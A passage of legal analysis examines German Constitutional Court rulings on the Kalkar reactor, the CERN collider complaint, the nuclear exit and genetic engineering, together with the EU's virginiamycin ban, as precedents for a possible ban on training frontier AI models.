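A developer who challenged a training ban would be asking the court to strike down a statute. The table's "disproportionate" entries therefore have the least support in actual judgments. A German court that thought the ban excessive would be more likely to require an exemption for low-risk research than to hold that the freedom to train frontier models outweighs the fear of a catastrophe.

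## Nuclear reactors and the CERN collider in the German Constitutional Court

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has heard cases about technologies that people feared could kill on a very large scale, though no German judge has yet had to assess the risk of an AI catastrophe. One case concerned a nuclear reactor and another the particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In both, a private citizen wanted the state to stop a project that it had licensed or supported, whereas a developer who challenges a ban on training AI models wants the state to leave a project alone. The two rulings bear on such a ban only indirectly, because they address when the state must act rather than when it may.

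Claims of this kind rest on the state's duty to protect. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law guarantees the right to life and physical integrity. The court reads it as forbidding the state to kill or injure people and also requiring it to protect their life and health from others, such as companies or scientists.

### The fast breeder at Kalkar

In December 1972 the authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first partial permit for a nuclear power station at Kalkar. It was to have a fast breeder reactor, which burns a mixture of uranium and plutonium in its core and produces new plutonium fuel from a surrounding layer of uranium-238. A farmer who lived about a kilometre from the site sued to have the permit revoked.

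The farmer lost in an administrative court in Düsseldorf and appealed to the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for every reactor, which the authorities may grant only if the applicant has taken every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The section does not mention fast breeders. In 1977 the appeal judges suspended the case and referred the section to the Constitutional Court. The abstract *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) records their view that the section violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it allowed fast breeders.

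The appeal judges were concerned about who had made the decision. A country that adopted breeder reactors would have to produce, store and transport large amounts of plutonium, and one form, plutonium-239, has a half-life of 24,390 years. The judges thought this too consequential, and too hard to reverse, for officials to settle by granting licences under a general clause.

The farmer's own objections, which appear in a Chinese translation of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's judgment published by Taiwan's judiciary, *【快滋生反應器核電廠案】判決* (1978), went further. He argued that five kilograms of plutonium would make a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and that an accident at Kalkar could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer. He also expected the state to watch nuclear workers, their relatives and their acquaintances so closely that political freedom would suffer. The federal government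 replied that parliament had breeders in mind when it passed the Act. Parliament had since amended the Act four times without excluding them, and had spent nearly three billion marks on developing them.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act. It agreed with the appeal court that only the legislature may decide whether to permit nuclear energy, because the decision has far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. But it held that parliament had already made that decision in the Act, and that the decision covered fast breeder reactors.

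Nobody could yet tell whether breeder reactors would prove useful or harmful. Kalkar was only a prototype, and parliament would not decide on large-scale use before the 1990s. The judges held that in such a situation the legislature and the government bear the political responsibility for doing what they think sensible. A court cannot replace their assessment with its own, because there are no legal criteria for such an assessment.

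The judges attached duties to this freedom. If unforeseen developments call the original decision into question, the constitution may require parliament to re-examine it. Where there is reasonable doubt whether a feared danger will arise, every organ of the state must try to recognise the danger in time and counter it. If a court extended this reasoning to AI, parliament would make the basic choice for or against frontier models and might have to revisit it as the evidence changed.

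### Residual risk and practical reason

The court also had to decide whether section 7 was too vague. It compared three ways in which a statute can refer to technical knowledge. A statute can require "generally recognized technical rules", so officials only need to find out what most practitioners accept, but the law then lags behind technology. It can refer to the state of the art, which does not depend on general recognition but is harder for officials and courts to establish. Section 7 goes further and refers to existing scientific knowledge, so the precautions it requires can change with the science. The court regarded this openness as an advantage because rigid safety rules would soon be out of date and would protect people less well.

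Even the strictest standard cannot make a reactor perfectly safe. Section 7 permits a licence although nobody can exclude future damage with certainty, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk. The Bundesverfassungsgericht explained in the sixth headnote of the judgment why the constitution tolerates this risk. Requiring the legislature to exclude every danger with certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and make it almost impossible to license any technology. An estimate based on practical reason has to be enough. Uncertainties beyond the threshold of practical reason are inescapable, and all citizens have to bear them as part of living in society.

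The judges applied the standard of practical reason without naming an acceptable accident rate. They said only that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the type and consequences of the harm. Lawyers and engineers commonly think of risk this way. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, explains that the size of a technical risk depends on the probability and likely extent of the damage.

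The breeder at Kalkar never went into operation. Public protest, financing problems and a change in party politics ended the programme.

### The complaint about black holes

Three decades later, the court heard a case about a danger whose existence was disputed. CERN, which Germany supported together with 19 other states, had built the Large Hadron Collider, an underground ring about 27 kilometres long that accelerates protons almost to the speed of light and makes them collide. Under one theory of gravity, collisions at high enough energies might create miniature black holes. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres away, feared that one of them would grow until it destroyed the Earth. She believed that, in the worst case, this would happen in less than five years.

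She wanted Germany to use its powers under international law to keep the collider's energy at a level older accelerators had already reached, at least until somebody had empirically refuted her warning. She did not ask for a shutdown. Two administrative courts rejected her request, and she went to the Constitutional Court.

Most physicists saw no danger, for several independent reasons. The collider might not produce black holes. If it did, they should evaporate at once through a process Stephen Hawking predicted. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm. And certain very dense stars would not exist if miniature black holes could destroy celestial bodies.

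On 18 February 2010 a chamber of the court, a small panel of its judges, declined to take the case. The order, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2010), has less authority than a judgment by a full senate such as *Kalkar*, but it contains the court's most direct discussion of a harm on this scale. The complainant had sought only urgent relief in the lower courts and had not waited for a final decision there. The judges did not treat this as a procedural bar (paragraph 8), because the collider would reach the energy she feared before such a decision came, and if she was right, her loss would be permanent.

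In paragraph 11 the judges wrote that the state breaches its duty to protect only if it takes no precautions at all, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable, completely inadequate or far short of what the aim requires. Courts do not have to help unproven scientific theories prevail. But officials who enter scientifically unexplored territory have a heightened responsibility and must base their risk assessment on as much information as possible.

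Under paragraph 12, the greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. If many people could suffer severe harm, an early sign that the danger is developing is in principle enough. If a scientific project could cause harm of "apocalyptic" extent, the judges went further and required that such harm be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology.

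According to paragraph 13, the state must take suitable precautions against catastrophic or apocalyptic harm if the harm is a comprehensible possibility that scientists discuss or at least cannot fully rule out. If the state itself takes part in the risky activity, it must stop doing so. Citizens have to bear the residual risk, which includes hypothetical chains of events for which there are no reasonable grounds.

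On their own, these two paragraphs seem to favour the complainant, because no harm is greater than the destruction of the Earth and a minority of scientists thought it possible.

### What a warning must contain

The judges nevertheless rejected the complaint as inadmissible because the complainant had not substantiated it. They held in paragraph 15 that anyone who accuses the state of neglecting its duty to protect must first show that a danger exists. A few isolated warnings do not oblige the state to investigate further, let alone refute them. The judges added in paragraph 16 that without some minimum standard, officials could not tell the warnings they have to pursue from irrelevant prophecies.

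The complainant tried to place this burden on the government. But according to paragraph 21, even the scientists who shared her fear claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most of their colleagues rejected the premises and considered the scenarios disproved. The judges allowed the government to rely on established science, though they acknowledged that new experience can correct any scientific knowledge. Physicists always disagree about something, so if any theory not yet disproved could block an experiment, they could not carry out any experiments.

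In paragraphs 24 to 26, the court explains what would have been enough. A warning has to engage with counter-examples, meet the level of argument usual in the field, and make no additional assumptions that contradict what the field has established. It cannot rest on a general distrust of the laws of physics. The complainant had introduced ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even outlined.

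The warning must also describe a course of events that others can test independently. The complainant predicted a disaster and then cited that disaster as evidence that the experiment was dangerous. The judges wrote that if courts accepted such reasoning, people could stop any research by tailoring a warning to it.

The complainant also could not make up for these gaps by pointing to the size of the harm, because the state must act on a warning of great harm only if the warning is substantiated. The judges contrasted her case with *Kalkar* and a second nuclear ruling. In those cases, everyone agreed that reactors contain deadly radioactivity, and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. The complainant in the CERN case wanted protection from a danger that, in the government's view, did not exist. The news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quoted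 the court as saying that she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about."

This appears to conflict with paragraph 13, which requires the state to take precautions against a possibility that experts cannot fully exclude. But that duty seems to cover only comprehensible possibilities, so someone must show how the harm could come about before experts' doubts count against the project. After that, the state cannot wait for proof. The judges did not say how detailed the mechanism must be or how many scientists must take it seriously, and a dispute about AI warnings would probably depend on both.

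The order also protects research more directly. Under paragraph 14, the state may accept unavoidable residual risks when it supports science, because large experiments in unexplored areas can always produce surprises. In return, the state must exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk. Courts must not make these requirements so strict that they stifle research.

### When the experts have a stake

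A court in North Rhine-Westphalia also ruled in CERN's favour in a later case. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, it relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports to conclude that the state of science ruled out a hazard. The court thus accepted the safety assessment of the organisation whose project was being challenged.

The American legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) asks in *The Black Hole Case* what a judge should do with a request to stop the collider when nearly every qualified witness has something to lose. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* quotes his summary: "The experts are either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives." An injunction would damage particle physicists' careers, and wrongly refusing one would kill them along with everyone else.

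When American judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence, one factor they consider is whether the scientific community generally accepts it. Johnson thinks this factor is of little use here, because the claim is that the community has misjudged the risk of its own experiment. If most physicists had accepted the warning, they would have halted construction long before anyone went to court.

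Cost-benefit analysis does not settle the matter either. The judge and scholar Richard Posner tried it for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting, and assumed a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10 million. This gave an expected loss of $500 million over ten years and left the project with a net loss of $100 million. Johnson used assumptions he considered equally defensible, raising the research benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the result depends entirely on whether "no risk of any significance" means zero or one in a trillion.

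Johnson therefore wants judges to examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. A judge can ask whether the theory behind a safety assurance is new or still changing, and how likely the work is to contain mistakes. Witnesses can testify about pressure to agree, and documents can show who stood to gain.

The history of the safety case gave Johnson some reason for concern. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make black holes. Two years later, theorists found that the new collider might make them if space has extra dimensions. The safety case then relied on the black holes evaporating, which a leading expert questioned in 2004. By 2008 it relied on observations of eight white dwarf stars, and a 2007 paper was the only source for five of them.

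The possibility of error matters most when the stated risk is tiny. Johnson draws here on the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who point out that an expert's figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion. Ord's team cites evidence that journals retract at least 6.3 in every 100,000 papers in the life sciences, which can serve as a low estimate of the chance that the experts' argument is wrong. Suppose also, for illustration, that the risk would be one in a thousand if their argument were wrong. The total risk is then about 64 in a billion, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows what risk to assume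 in that case.

Johnson's evidence of bias is more concrete. One safety paper on the earlier American collider had four authors, three of whom planned to run experiments there. The four at first said that a risk of less than 1 in 5,000, calculated under one set of assumptions, left a comfortable margin of error. They revised the paper after Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out problems with it. Johnson also found that the two main papers on black holes at CERN were written entirely by people affiliated with CERN. He writes that a drug company would cause a scandal if it relied on a similar study by its own staff.

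Johnson still thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. Courts that refused to hear such cases would place the judgments of scientific communities beyond the law, but courts that always chose caution would let frivolous objectors halt any science too complex for laypeople to follow. The German judges also worried about such objectors. Johnson expected similar disputes over other technologies, including artificial intelligence.

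*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports replies from CERN's defenders, who were not persuaded. James Gillies, CERN's head of communications, said that outside scientists had reviewed the safety work and that the member states had to endorse CERN's operations. The theorist John Ellis, who had helped write the 2008 safety report, objected that a court cannot avoid the question of whether the science is right. He argued that the same observation about cosmic rays rules out every new speculation. On that view, the changes in the safety case look less alarming than they do in Johnson's account. Don Lincoln, a physicist who worked on one of the collider's experiments, feared that a skilled speaker could persuade a court to reject a scientific fact. Kent would rather have independent experts assess such an experiment before anyone builds it.

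Ellis's objection limits what Johnson's method can do. Evidence of bias can be a reason to trust a safety assurance less, but paragraph 15 of the German order requires an explanation of how the Earth would be destroyed, which such evidence cannot provide. Johnson's questions would be more useful under paragraph 14, which requires the state to exhaust the available sources of knowledge. A government that had listened only to a project's own scientists would struggle to claim it had done this.

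### What the state may do without being obliged to

A citizen who cannot force the state to act may still persuade parliament to act. The Constitutional Court considered that situation in a case about Germany's exit from nuclear power.

In late 2010 parliament extended the operating lives of German nuclear power stations by an average of twelve years. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, it withdrew the extension and set fixed dates for closing the stations. E.ON, RWE and two companies linked to the Swedish group Vattenfall complained to the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that the law violated their property rights. By then almost everyone agreed that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German reactors.

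According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), parliament may try to eliminate a residual risk even if only its political willingness to accept that risk has changed. *Kalkar* had required citizens to bear the residual risk of a technology that parliament permitted, and the 2016 judgment allowed parliament to try to remove that risk.

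The judges also found the law suitable even though foreign reactors near the border still exposed Germany to a nuclear risk, because it reduced the risk within Germany. A state could use this point to defend a national ban on training AI models against the objection that laboratories abroad will continue training them. The comparison is imperfect because closing a German reactor removes the risk from that reactor, whereas a foreign company might build the model that a German company had to give up.

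The operators won on narrower points. The law prevented some of them from using up their 2002 electricity allowances, and it provided no compensation for investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension. This fits the pattern Petersen found in the court's rulings against statutes.

The judges gave parliament especially wide latitude because nuclear power carries extreme risks, leaves waste that nobody knows how to dispose of, and supplies the population with energy. Their ruling therefore does not establish that parliament may ban any technology it has come to dislike. Parliament had also decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the operators did not challenge that decision. The dispute was mainly about corporate property, while an AI developer might also be able to invoke freedom of research. Above all, the danger from a reactor is well understood. If a court doubted that frontier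 models could cause a catastrophe, it might not treat a political change of mind as sufficient reason to restrict them.

### Less proof or more

The sliding rule in the CERN order appears to contradict Alexy's second law of balancing. The sliding rule requires less proof as the possible harm grows, while Alexy's law requires more proof as the burden on a right grows. A training ban meant to prevent human extinction addresses an extreme harm but also heavily burdens rights, so the sliding rule seems to lower the proof required and Alexy's law to raise it.

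The sliding rule determines how probable a harm must be before the state has to protect people against it, whereas Alexy's law determines how certain the state's premises must be before it may restrict someone's right to a given degree. The state can often satisfy both by matching the measure to the evidence. Suppose scientists describe a coherent way in which a new type of model could cause mass deaths, but have little evidence that it would. The sliding rule may then require the state to act, while Alexy's law permits only a light measure, such as a duty to report safety tests. The reports might supply the evidence for a stricter measure, or show that none is needed.

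Alexy's scale has a top grade for harms, but the sliding rule has no such ceiling, so the required probability keeps falling as the harm grows. The court has not said how fast it falls. However large the harm, the court requires every warning to be coherent and testable, so nobody can force the state to act merely by imagining a larger disaster.

The rules conflict when no light measure would work. If the evidence for a catastrophe were plausible but no better, and only a training ban could prevent it, the state would have a duty to protect its citizens. But the ban would be disproportionate on Alexy's three-step scale with equal abstract weights. A court could resolve the conflict by giving life more weight than the developer's freedom, or by holding that the duty to protect never requires more than the constitution allows. The judges in the CERN case did not have to choose, because the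 complainant had not shown a danger.

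## Germany's restrictions on genetic engineering

In the reactor and collider cases, citizens wanted the state to prevent a danger. In its judgment of 24 November 2010 (1 BvF 2/05), the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) dealt with the opposite complaint, that parliament had restricted genetic engineering too heavily when nobody had shown it to be dangerous. The court upheld the limits on research, business and property, although scientists had not settled how large the risks were. This judgment is the closest German precedent for the case an AI developer would bring.

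### Saxony-Anhalt's challenge

A genetically modified organism (GMO) carries genetic material that people have altered in a way that does not occur through natural crossing. Plant breeders hope for crops that yield more, keep longer or supply medicines. Opponents fear unintended side effects in plants that can reproduce and spread outdoors. Germany has had a Genetic Engineering Act since 1990. Parliament tightened it in 2004 and relaxed some of its rules in 2008. The Act is meant to protect people and the environment, but also to provide a legal framework for research and to let conventional, organic and genetically modified farming exist side by side ("coexistence").

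The government of Saxony-Anhalt, a state in eastern Germany, asked the court to strike down the stricter rules. It used abstract judicial review, which lets a state government challenge a federal statute without waiting for a farmer or researcher to complain. In its summary of the case, *Normenkontrolle GenTG* (Sachsen-Anhalt, 2005), the state argued that the new rules made every field trial an incalculable economic risk and would probably bring research on modified plants, which depends on such trials, nearly to a standstill in Germany. It also argued that regulators had already examined every organism they approved for sale, so no remaining danger could justify further burdens. Vogel (2010), in *Germany's High Court Preserves Restrictions on GM crops*, reported that the state regarded the public database of plantings as an invitation to activists to destroy crops.

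Saxony-Anhalt's most ambitious argument drew on the pharmacy ruling of 1958. According to Bickenbach's *Die Freiheit, Wissen zu schaffen zur Minderung der Last des Nichtwissens*, a critical article on the judgment, the state said the rules effectively kept research companies out of an occupation. The ruling's strict standard for barriers to entry would then apply, and the state saw no danger that met it.

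### The duty of care

According to the press release on the judgment, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court began by arguing that genetic engineering intervenes in the elementary structures of life, that its consequences are extremely hard or impossible to reverse, and that modified material is hard to contain once it is in the environment. Because science had not conclusively assessed the long-term consequences, the court found that the legislature had a "particular duty of care". The legislature also had to comply with Article 20a of the Basic Law, added in 1994, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility for future generations.

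The duty placed on parliament mostly worked in parliament's favour, because it explained why lawmakers could act before any damage had occurred. In the key passage, paragraph 142 of the judgment, as reported by Bickenbach, the court held that the legislature was entitled to assume that GMOs carry a "basic risk". While the science remained unresolved, the legislature did not need empirical proof of how dangerous the organisms and their offspring were.

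The Federal Constitutional Court used this reasoning to uphold the Act's broad definitions, which also cover plants that arise by chance when plants in a field trial pollinate another crop. In the court's view, the risk is no smaller even if nobody intended the pollination or could have avoided it. If parliament had left such plants unregulated, it would have risked failing in its responsibility to protect natural resources.

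Parliament therefore needed much less to justify acting than the complainant in the CERN case had needed to force the state to act. But the two dangers also differed. Pollen does travel between fields, and Saxony-Anhalt itself complained that researchers could not always prevent this. It was uncertain only whether the spread would harm health or nature. The judgment does not show that a legislature may restrict research because of a danger whose mechanism nobody can describe.

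### The public register

The Act requires farmers to report their plantings to a federal register at least three months before sowing. Researchers who release an unapproved organism must report it at least three working days before the release. Anyone can look up online which organism is growing, how it has been modified, and the location and size of the field. The register also holds the farmer's name and address, but the authority discloses them only to applicants who show a justified interest, and only if the farmer's interest in secrecy does not outweigh it.

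The main right at stake was informational self-determination, people's right to decide who learns what about their lives. The Federal Constitutional Court found that even the public part of the register interfered with this right, because people nearby often know who farms which field.

At the first stage of the proportionality test, the court accepted several aims, including environmental monitoring and coexistence. It also held that transparency is itself a legitimate aim, because information about releases helps citizens form opinions in a democracy and strengthens their control over what the state permits. This matters when the evidence of harm is weak, since a register serves transparency even if the crops are harmless. The court did not use Alexy's weight formula, but under that formula the premises behind transparency would be reliable even if those behind the feared damage were only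 plausible.

The suitability requirement was easy to meet, because authorities that know where modified crops grow can watch for long-term or unforeseen effects, and neighbours who learn of a planting in time can protect their own harvest.

In assessing necessity, the court allowed the legislature room for judgment and prediction and asked only whether a milder method was "evidently" as effective. It considered two alternatives, publishing only the municipality or giving the exact location only on application, but neither would have produced the same transparency or let neighbours plan as early. The authorities also could not rely on the files from the approval process, because those identify the company that first sells a product, not the farmers who later grow it.

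At the balancing stage, the judges called the register a serious interference. It combines separate facts into new information, the law punishes a failure to report with a fine, and people who retrieve the data online can use them for any purpose, including planning a crime against the farmer. The judges then listed factors that made the interference less severe. Farmers prompt it themselves by doing something that may affect others, reporting takes little effort, the data concern only their work, and most people who see an entry do not know whose field it is. The court regarded the register, with the names kept in its closed part, as a workable compromise. A judge using Alexy's formula would have to decide whether to grade the interference before or after considering these mitigating factors, and the result could depend on that choice.

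The threat of vandalism did not change the outcome. Opponents had obstructed plantings before the register existed, and the court expected the police and the criminal law to deal with such acts. The court also found that the register had not so far created a danger that obliged parliament to give farmers more protection, so it could rule differently if such a danger arose.

The court considered freedom of research only briefly. Scientists who grow modified plants must also report them, which affects the conditions of their work. The court held that this burden "does not carry great weight" and is justified by the protection of other constitutional interests. It also rejected the objection based on business secrets, because passers-by can see a crop growing in the open, and the constitution does not protect a company's interest in avoiding the bad image of genetic engineering.

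### The precautionary duty

The second measure applies to organisms that regulators have approved for sale. People who grow them, process them or sell them commercially must take precautions to keep them from substantially interfering with health, the environment or other kinds of farming. They fulfil this duty by following good professional practice, such as keeping pollen away from neighbouring crops. Anyone who handles the organisms commercially must also have suitable knowledge and equipment.

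The duty applies earlier than ordinary police law, which requires a specific danger before the authorities may step in. The court accepted this as a legitimate response to uncertain knowledge and forecasts. In 2008 parliament had weakened the duty. Neighbours could now waive their protection, and they would lose it if they didn't answer a grower's enquiry within a month. The court still found the duty suitable because parliament could decide how strictly to pursue its aim.

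Saxony-Anhalt had argued that the approval procedure made further precautions unnecessary. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that regulators who approve a crop are forecasting that it will not cause unjustifiable harm, and they cannot rule out harm that nobody foresaw. The duty to take precautions protects people after the product has reached the market, and the judges saw no milder means that would protect them equally well.

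In the final balancing, the court conceded that the duty interfered considerably with freedom of occupation, but found it tolerable for growers. Farmers already knew how to keep crop varieties apart, and neighbours could agree to sow plants that flower at different times. The court gave the public aims more weight and allowed parliament broad discretion because society and science were still debating the technology. The criteria of the 1979 codetermination ruling conflict in such a case, and the court chose to be lenient.

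The court also remarked that the aims behind the duty could have justified rules on who may enter an occupation. This remark was not needed for the outcome, since the court had classified the duty as a rule about how people practise their occupation, but it weakens the argument from the 1958 pharmacy ruling. According to Bickenbach, the court had also long since given up that ruling's strict demands on the factual basis of the legislature's forecasts. A developer who described a ban on training AI models as a restriction on entering an occupation could therefore not count on the old standard.

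The judges held that the Act does not require precautions that are absolutely certain to work, because such a requirement could amount to a ban on organisms that the Act permits. Growers must avoid the spread of modified material as far as possible and otherwise keep it to a minimum. Authorities may require only what is necessary and reasonable in the particular case.

The same public interests justified the duty's effect on science. The court said freedom of research protects university experiments "in any event", and so left open how far it protects companies. Bickenbach thinks industrial researchers can also rely on this freedom if they work seriously, methodically and with enough independence, which has to be established case by case.

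### Liability to neighbours

Saxony-Anhalt mainly challenged section 36a, which covers liability. Under the German Civil Code, landowners must put up with minor effects from neighbouring land but can often stop substantial ones or claim compensation for them. Under section 36a, an escape of genetically modified material counts as substantial if, for example, the neighbour may no longer sell the harvest, has to label it as genetically modified, or can no longer use a label such as the one for organic produce. The grower is liable regardless of fault, even after following good practice. If several growers could have caused the contamination and nobody can tell which of them did, each is liable for all of it.

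The court did not regard this liability as a special burden on genetic engineering. Conventional and organic farmers are also liable to their neighbours without fault, and section 36a specified how the general rules applied to a new kind of case. The judges thought it fair that those who profit from a use of land and are best placed to prevent its side effects should pay for them.

They also considered milder alternatives. The seed industry had refused to set up a voluntary compensation fund. A state-supported fund would have passed the cost to the public, subsidised modified crops, and removed growers' incentive to consider the damage they might do to others.

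Research institutions are in a harder position than farmers. If they test an organism that regulators have not approved for sale, even traces at the limit of detection can make them liable. The Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that some gene transfer may be unavoidable in an open field, but held that the institutions bear this risk too and must therefore choose their sites with particular care. It recognised that the prospect of liability can determine which questions scientists ask and whether an experiment takes place.

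The court gave research considerable weight in the balancing. It repeated its earlier statement that science serves state and society best when it is free from considerations of usefulness, and noted that nobody can establish the safety of a modified plant without testing it outdoors. EU law allows such tests in stages, with each larger release depending on the results of the one before. But early experiments can be the most dangerous, because researchers may not yet know how an organism works or what it harms, and they may be unable to recover it. The court concluded that parliament could defensibly assume that research would continue under the German restrictions, and that the burden on scientists remained reasonable.

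Bickenbach considers this part of the judgment wrong. In his view, the threat of unlimited claims works in practice like a prohibition, especially where researchers cannot prevent the escape that leads to a claim. He also notes that the court did not go through the stages of the proportionality test in order when it examined the effect on science. He objects mainly that the law deters experiments that could show whether modified plants are harmful, so the lack of knowledge that justified the restriction may never be resolved. He would keep researchers liable but cap the amount, as the Act does elsewhere, or have a fund pay.

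The court's argument about incentives is a good answer to a fund that covers all losses. It is weaker against a cap on liability, which would leave part of the cost with the researcher. But under a cap, a neighbour would have to bear any loss above the limit unless someone else paid.

### The dispute over the science

Another critic, Kluth (2012), doubts in *Das Gentechnik-Urteil* that the science on the dangers of modified plants was as unsettled as the judges assumed. Kluth, a law professor in Halle and a judge on Saxony-Anhalt's constitutional court, wrote the study for InnoPlanta, an association that promotes plant biotechnology. He accepts that a legislature needs latitude when knowledge is limited, but only if it has first gathered the available findings thoroughly. He argues that courts should review this fact-gathering more strictly than the resulting decision, and that they must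 establish the state of scientific opinion themselves to do so. He considers the "basic risk" insufficiently substantiated.

Kluth also objects that the court mixed two kinds of reasons. Precautions against damage to health or nature depend on scientific evidence, but he argues that coexistence rests entirely on social and economic criteria, such as the freedom of farmers and consumers to choose.

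This distinction partly supports the judgment. An organic farmer who can no longer sell a harvest as organic has suffered a loss even if the pollen is harmless, so section 36a does not need proof of biological danger. But if the rules mainly protect the markets of other farmers, judges should weigh freedom of research against that interest, not against the more impressive interest in protecting life and the environment.

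The critics disagree about the state of the science. Bickenbach, who also thinks the court went too far, writes that the effects of GMOs on the environment as a whole are hardly known. The court was also concerned with long-term consequences, which a few years without visible damage cannot rule out. Kluth's demand for a thorough inquiry still stands despite these points. The CERN order had required the state to exhaust the available sources of knowledge before it supported a risky experiment, and a legislature with a particular duty of care can hardly claim the right to restrict research without looking at the evidence.

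Bickenbach argues that the lack of knowledge should instead count in favour of freedom. Courts usually defer to parliament's forecasts because they assume parliament knows more than they do. If nobody knows, in his view, that reason disappears, and the principle that the state must justify its interference should decide the matter. One reply is that the court in *Kalkar* deferred because it lacked legal criteria, not because parliament knew more.

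He also finds the term "basic risk" puzzling. If it means a residual risk, which citizens have to bear, the additional rules seem unnecessary. If it means something more serious, regulators should arguably not approve the organisms at all. The 2016 ruling on the nuclear exit has since weakened the first objection, because it allows parliament to reduce residual risks too.

### Registers, safety duties and liability for AI

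The judgment would help a German legislature most if it wanted to create a register of frontier models. The state could defend such a register as a way to inform the public and would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely. It could also divide the register into an open and a closed part, as the genetic engineering law does. But developers would have a better argument about business secrets than farmers had, because people can see a field from the road but not a training run inside a data centre, and details of a model's design can be valuable precisely because competitors do not know them. The judgment therefore gives clearer support for publishing that a model exists and what it can do than for publishing how the developer built it.

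The court's reasoning about approval is the most useful part of the ruling for safety duties. A developer whose model had passed every test before release might object to further monitoring, and the state could reply that a test result, like an approval, is a forecast. But the court upheld a duty that growers could fulfil. A law that required developers to prove that a model could never contribute to a catastrophe would demand absolute certainty, which the judges said the Genetic Engineering Act did not require, and might amount to a ban.

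Liability without fault could also extend to AI laboratories, including research laboratories. The German rule built on established law between neighbours and used labelling thresholds to define the damage, and an AI rule would have neither advantage. Liability also depends on someone being able to claim compensation and someone else being able to pay it. Neither is certain after a catastrophe, so liability would work better for accidents of ordinary size.

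This leaves open whether a state may forbid AI training altogether, because the Act permitted modified crops under conditions and bans on growing them were handled separately. In April 2009, the agriculture minister Ilse Aigner used a safeguard clause against Monsanto's maize MON 810 because of possible dangers to insects (Forum Recht, 2012). In *Nationale Anbaubeschränkungen und -verbote für gentechnisch veränderte Pflanzen*, a legal opinion for the Federal Agency for Nature Conservation, Winter (2015) examined separately whether national cultivation bans are constitutional.

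The argument from irreversibility would apply better to some AI models than to others. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies, much as a breeder cannot recall pollen. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off as long as it controls the weights.

Article 20a is harder to transfer, because it protects natural resources and animals. It might apply to an AI system that could cause an ecological disaster, but is unlikely to apply to one that threatened banks or elections. If the danger were to human life, the state would rely on Article 2(2), which does not mention future generations. The second headnote of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment bases the particular duty of care on the inconclusive state of knowledge and then names Article 20a as a further obligation. A government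 could argue from this that the duty applies to any technology whose long-term effects are unknown. A developer could answer that the court has recognised the duty only for organisms that reproduce and spread in nature.

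## Precaution in EU law, from an antibiotic ban to the AI Act

The German judges let parliament restrict modified crops without empirical proof of danger. EU courts had taken a similar position eight years earlier, though they asked for more evidence. They applied the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a risk before anyone has fully shown that it is real and how serious it is. Their case law matters for AI because the EU regulates the most capable models through its AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. A developer who objected to those rules would have to rely mainly on the EU's Charter.

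### The ban on virginiamycin

Farmers used to mix small doses of antibiotics, including virginiamycin, into feed to make healthy animals grow faster. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic they are often exposed to, and some experts feared that resistance would pass from bacteria in pigs and poultry to bacteria in people. Virginiamycin is closely related to medicines that doctors wanted to keep in reserve for infections that other antibiotics could no longer cure.

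Denmark banned the feed additive virginiamycin in January 1998 and sent its evidence to the European Commission, which consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition. The committee did not support a ban, concluding that virginiamycin in feed posed no real immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish authorities had not shown that resistance passed from animals to people. But Times Higher Education reported that the World Health Organization and other international, European and national bodies recommended in 1997 and 1998 that the practice end, either immediately or gradually.

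In December 1998 the Council, where the governments of the member states vote on EU laws, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics for use in animal feed. Nobody had yet proved that this use caused resistance in humans.

Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban and to suspend it until judgment. The court's president refused to suspend the ban because economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). The ban therefore stayed in force for the three years the case took. The court ruled against Pfizer on every point in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), case T-13/99.

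### Between proof and conjecture

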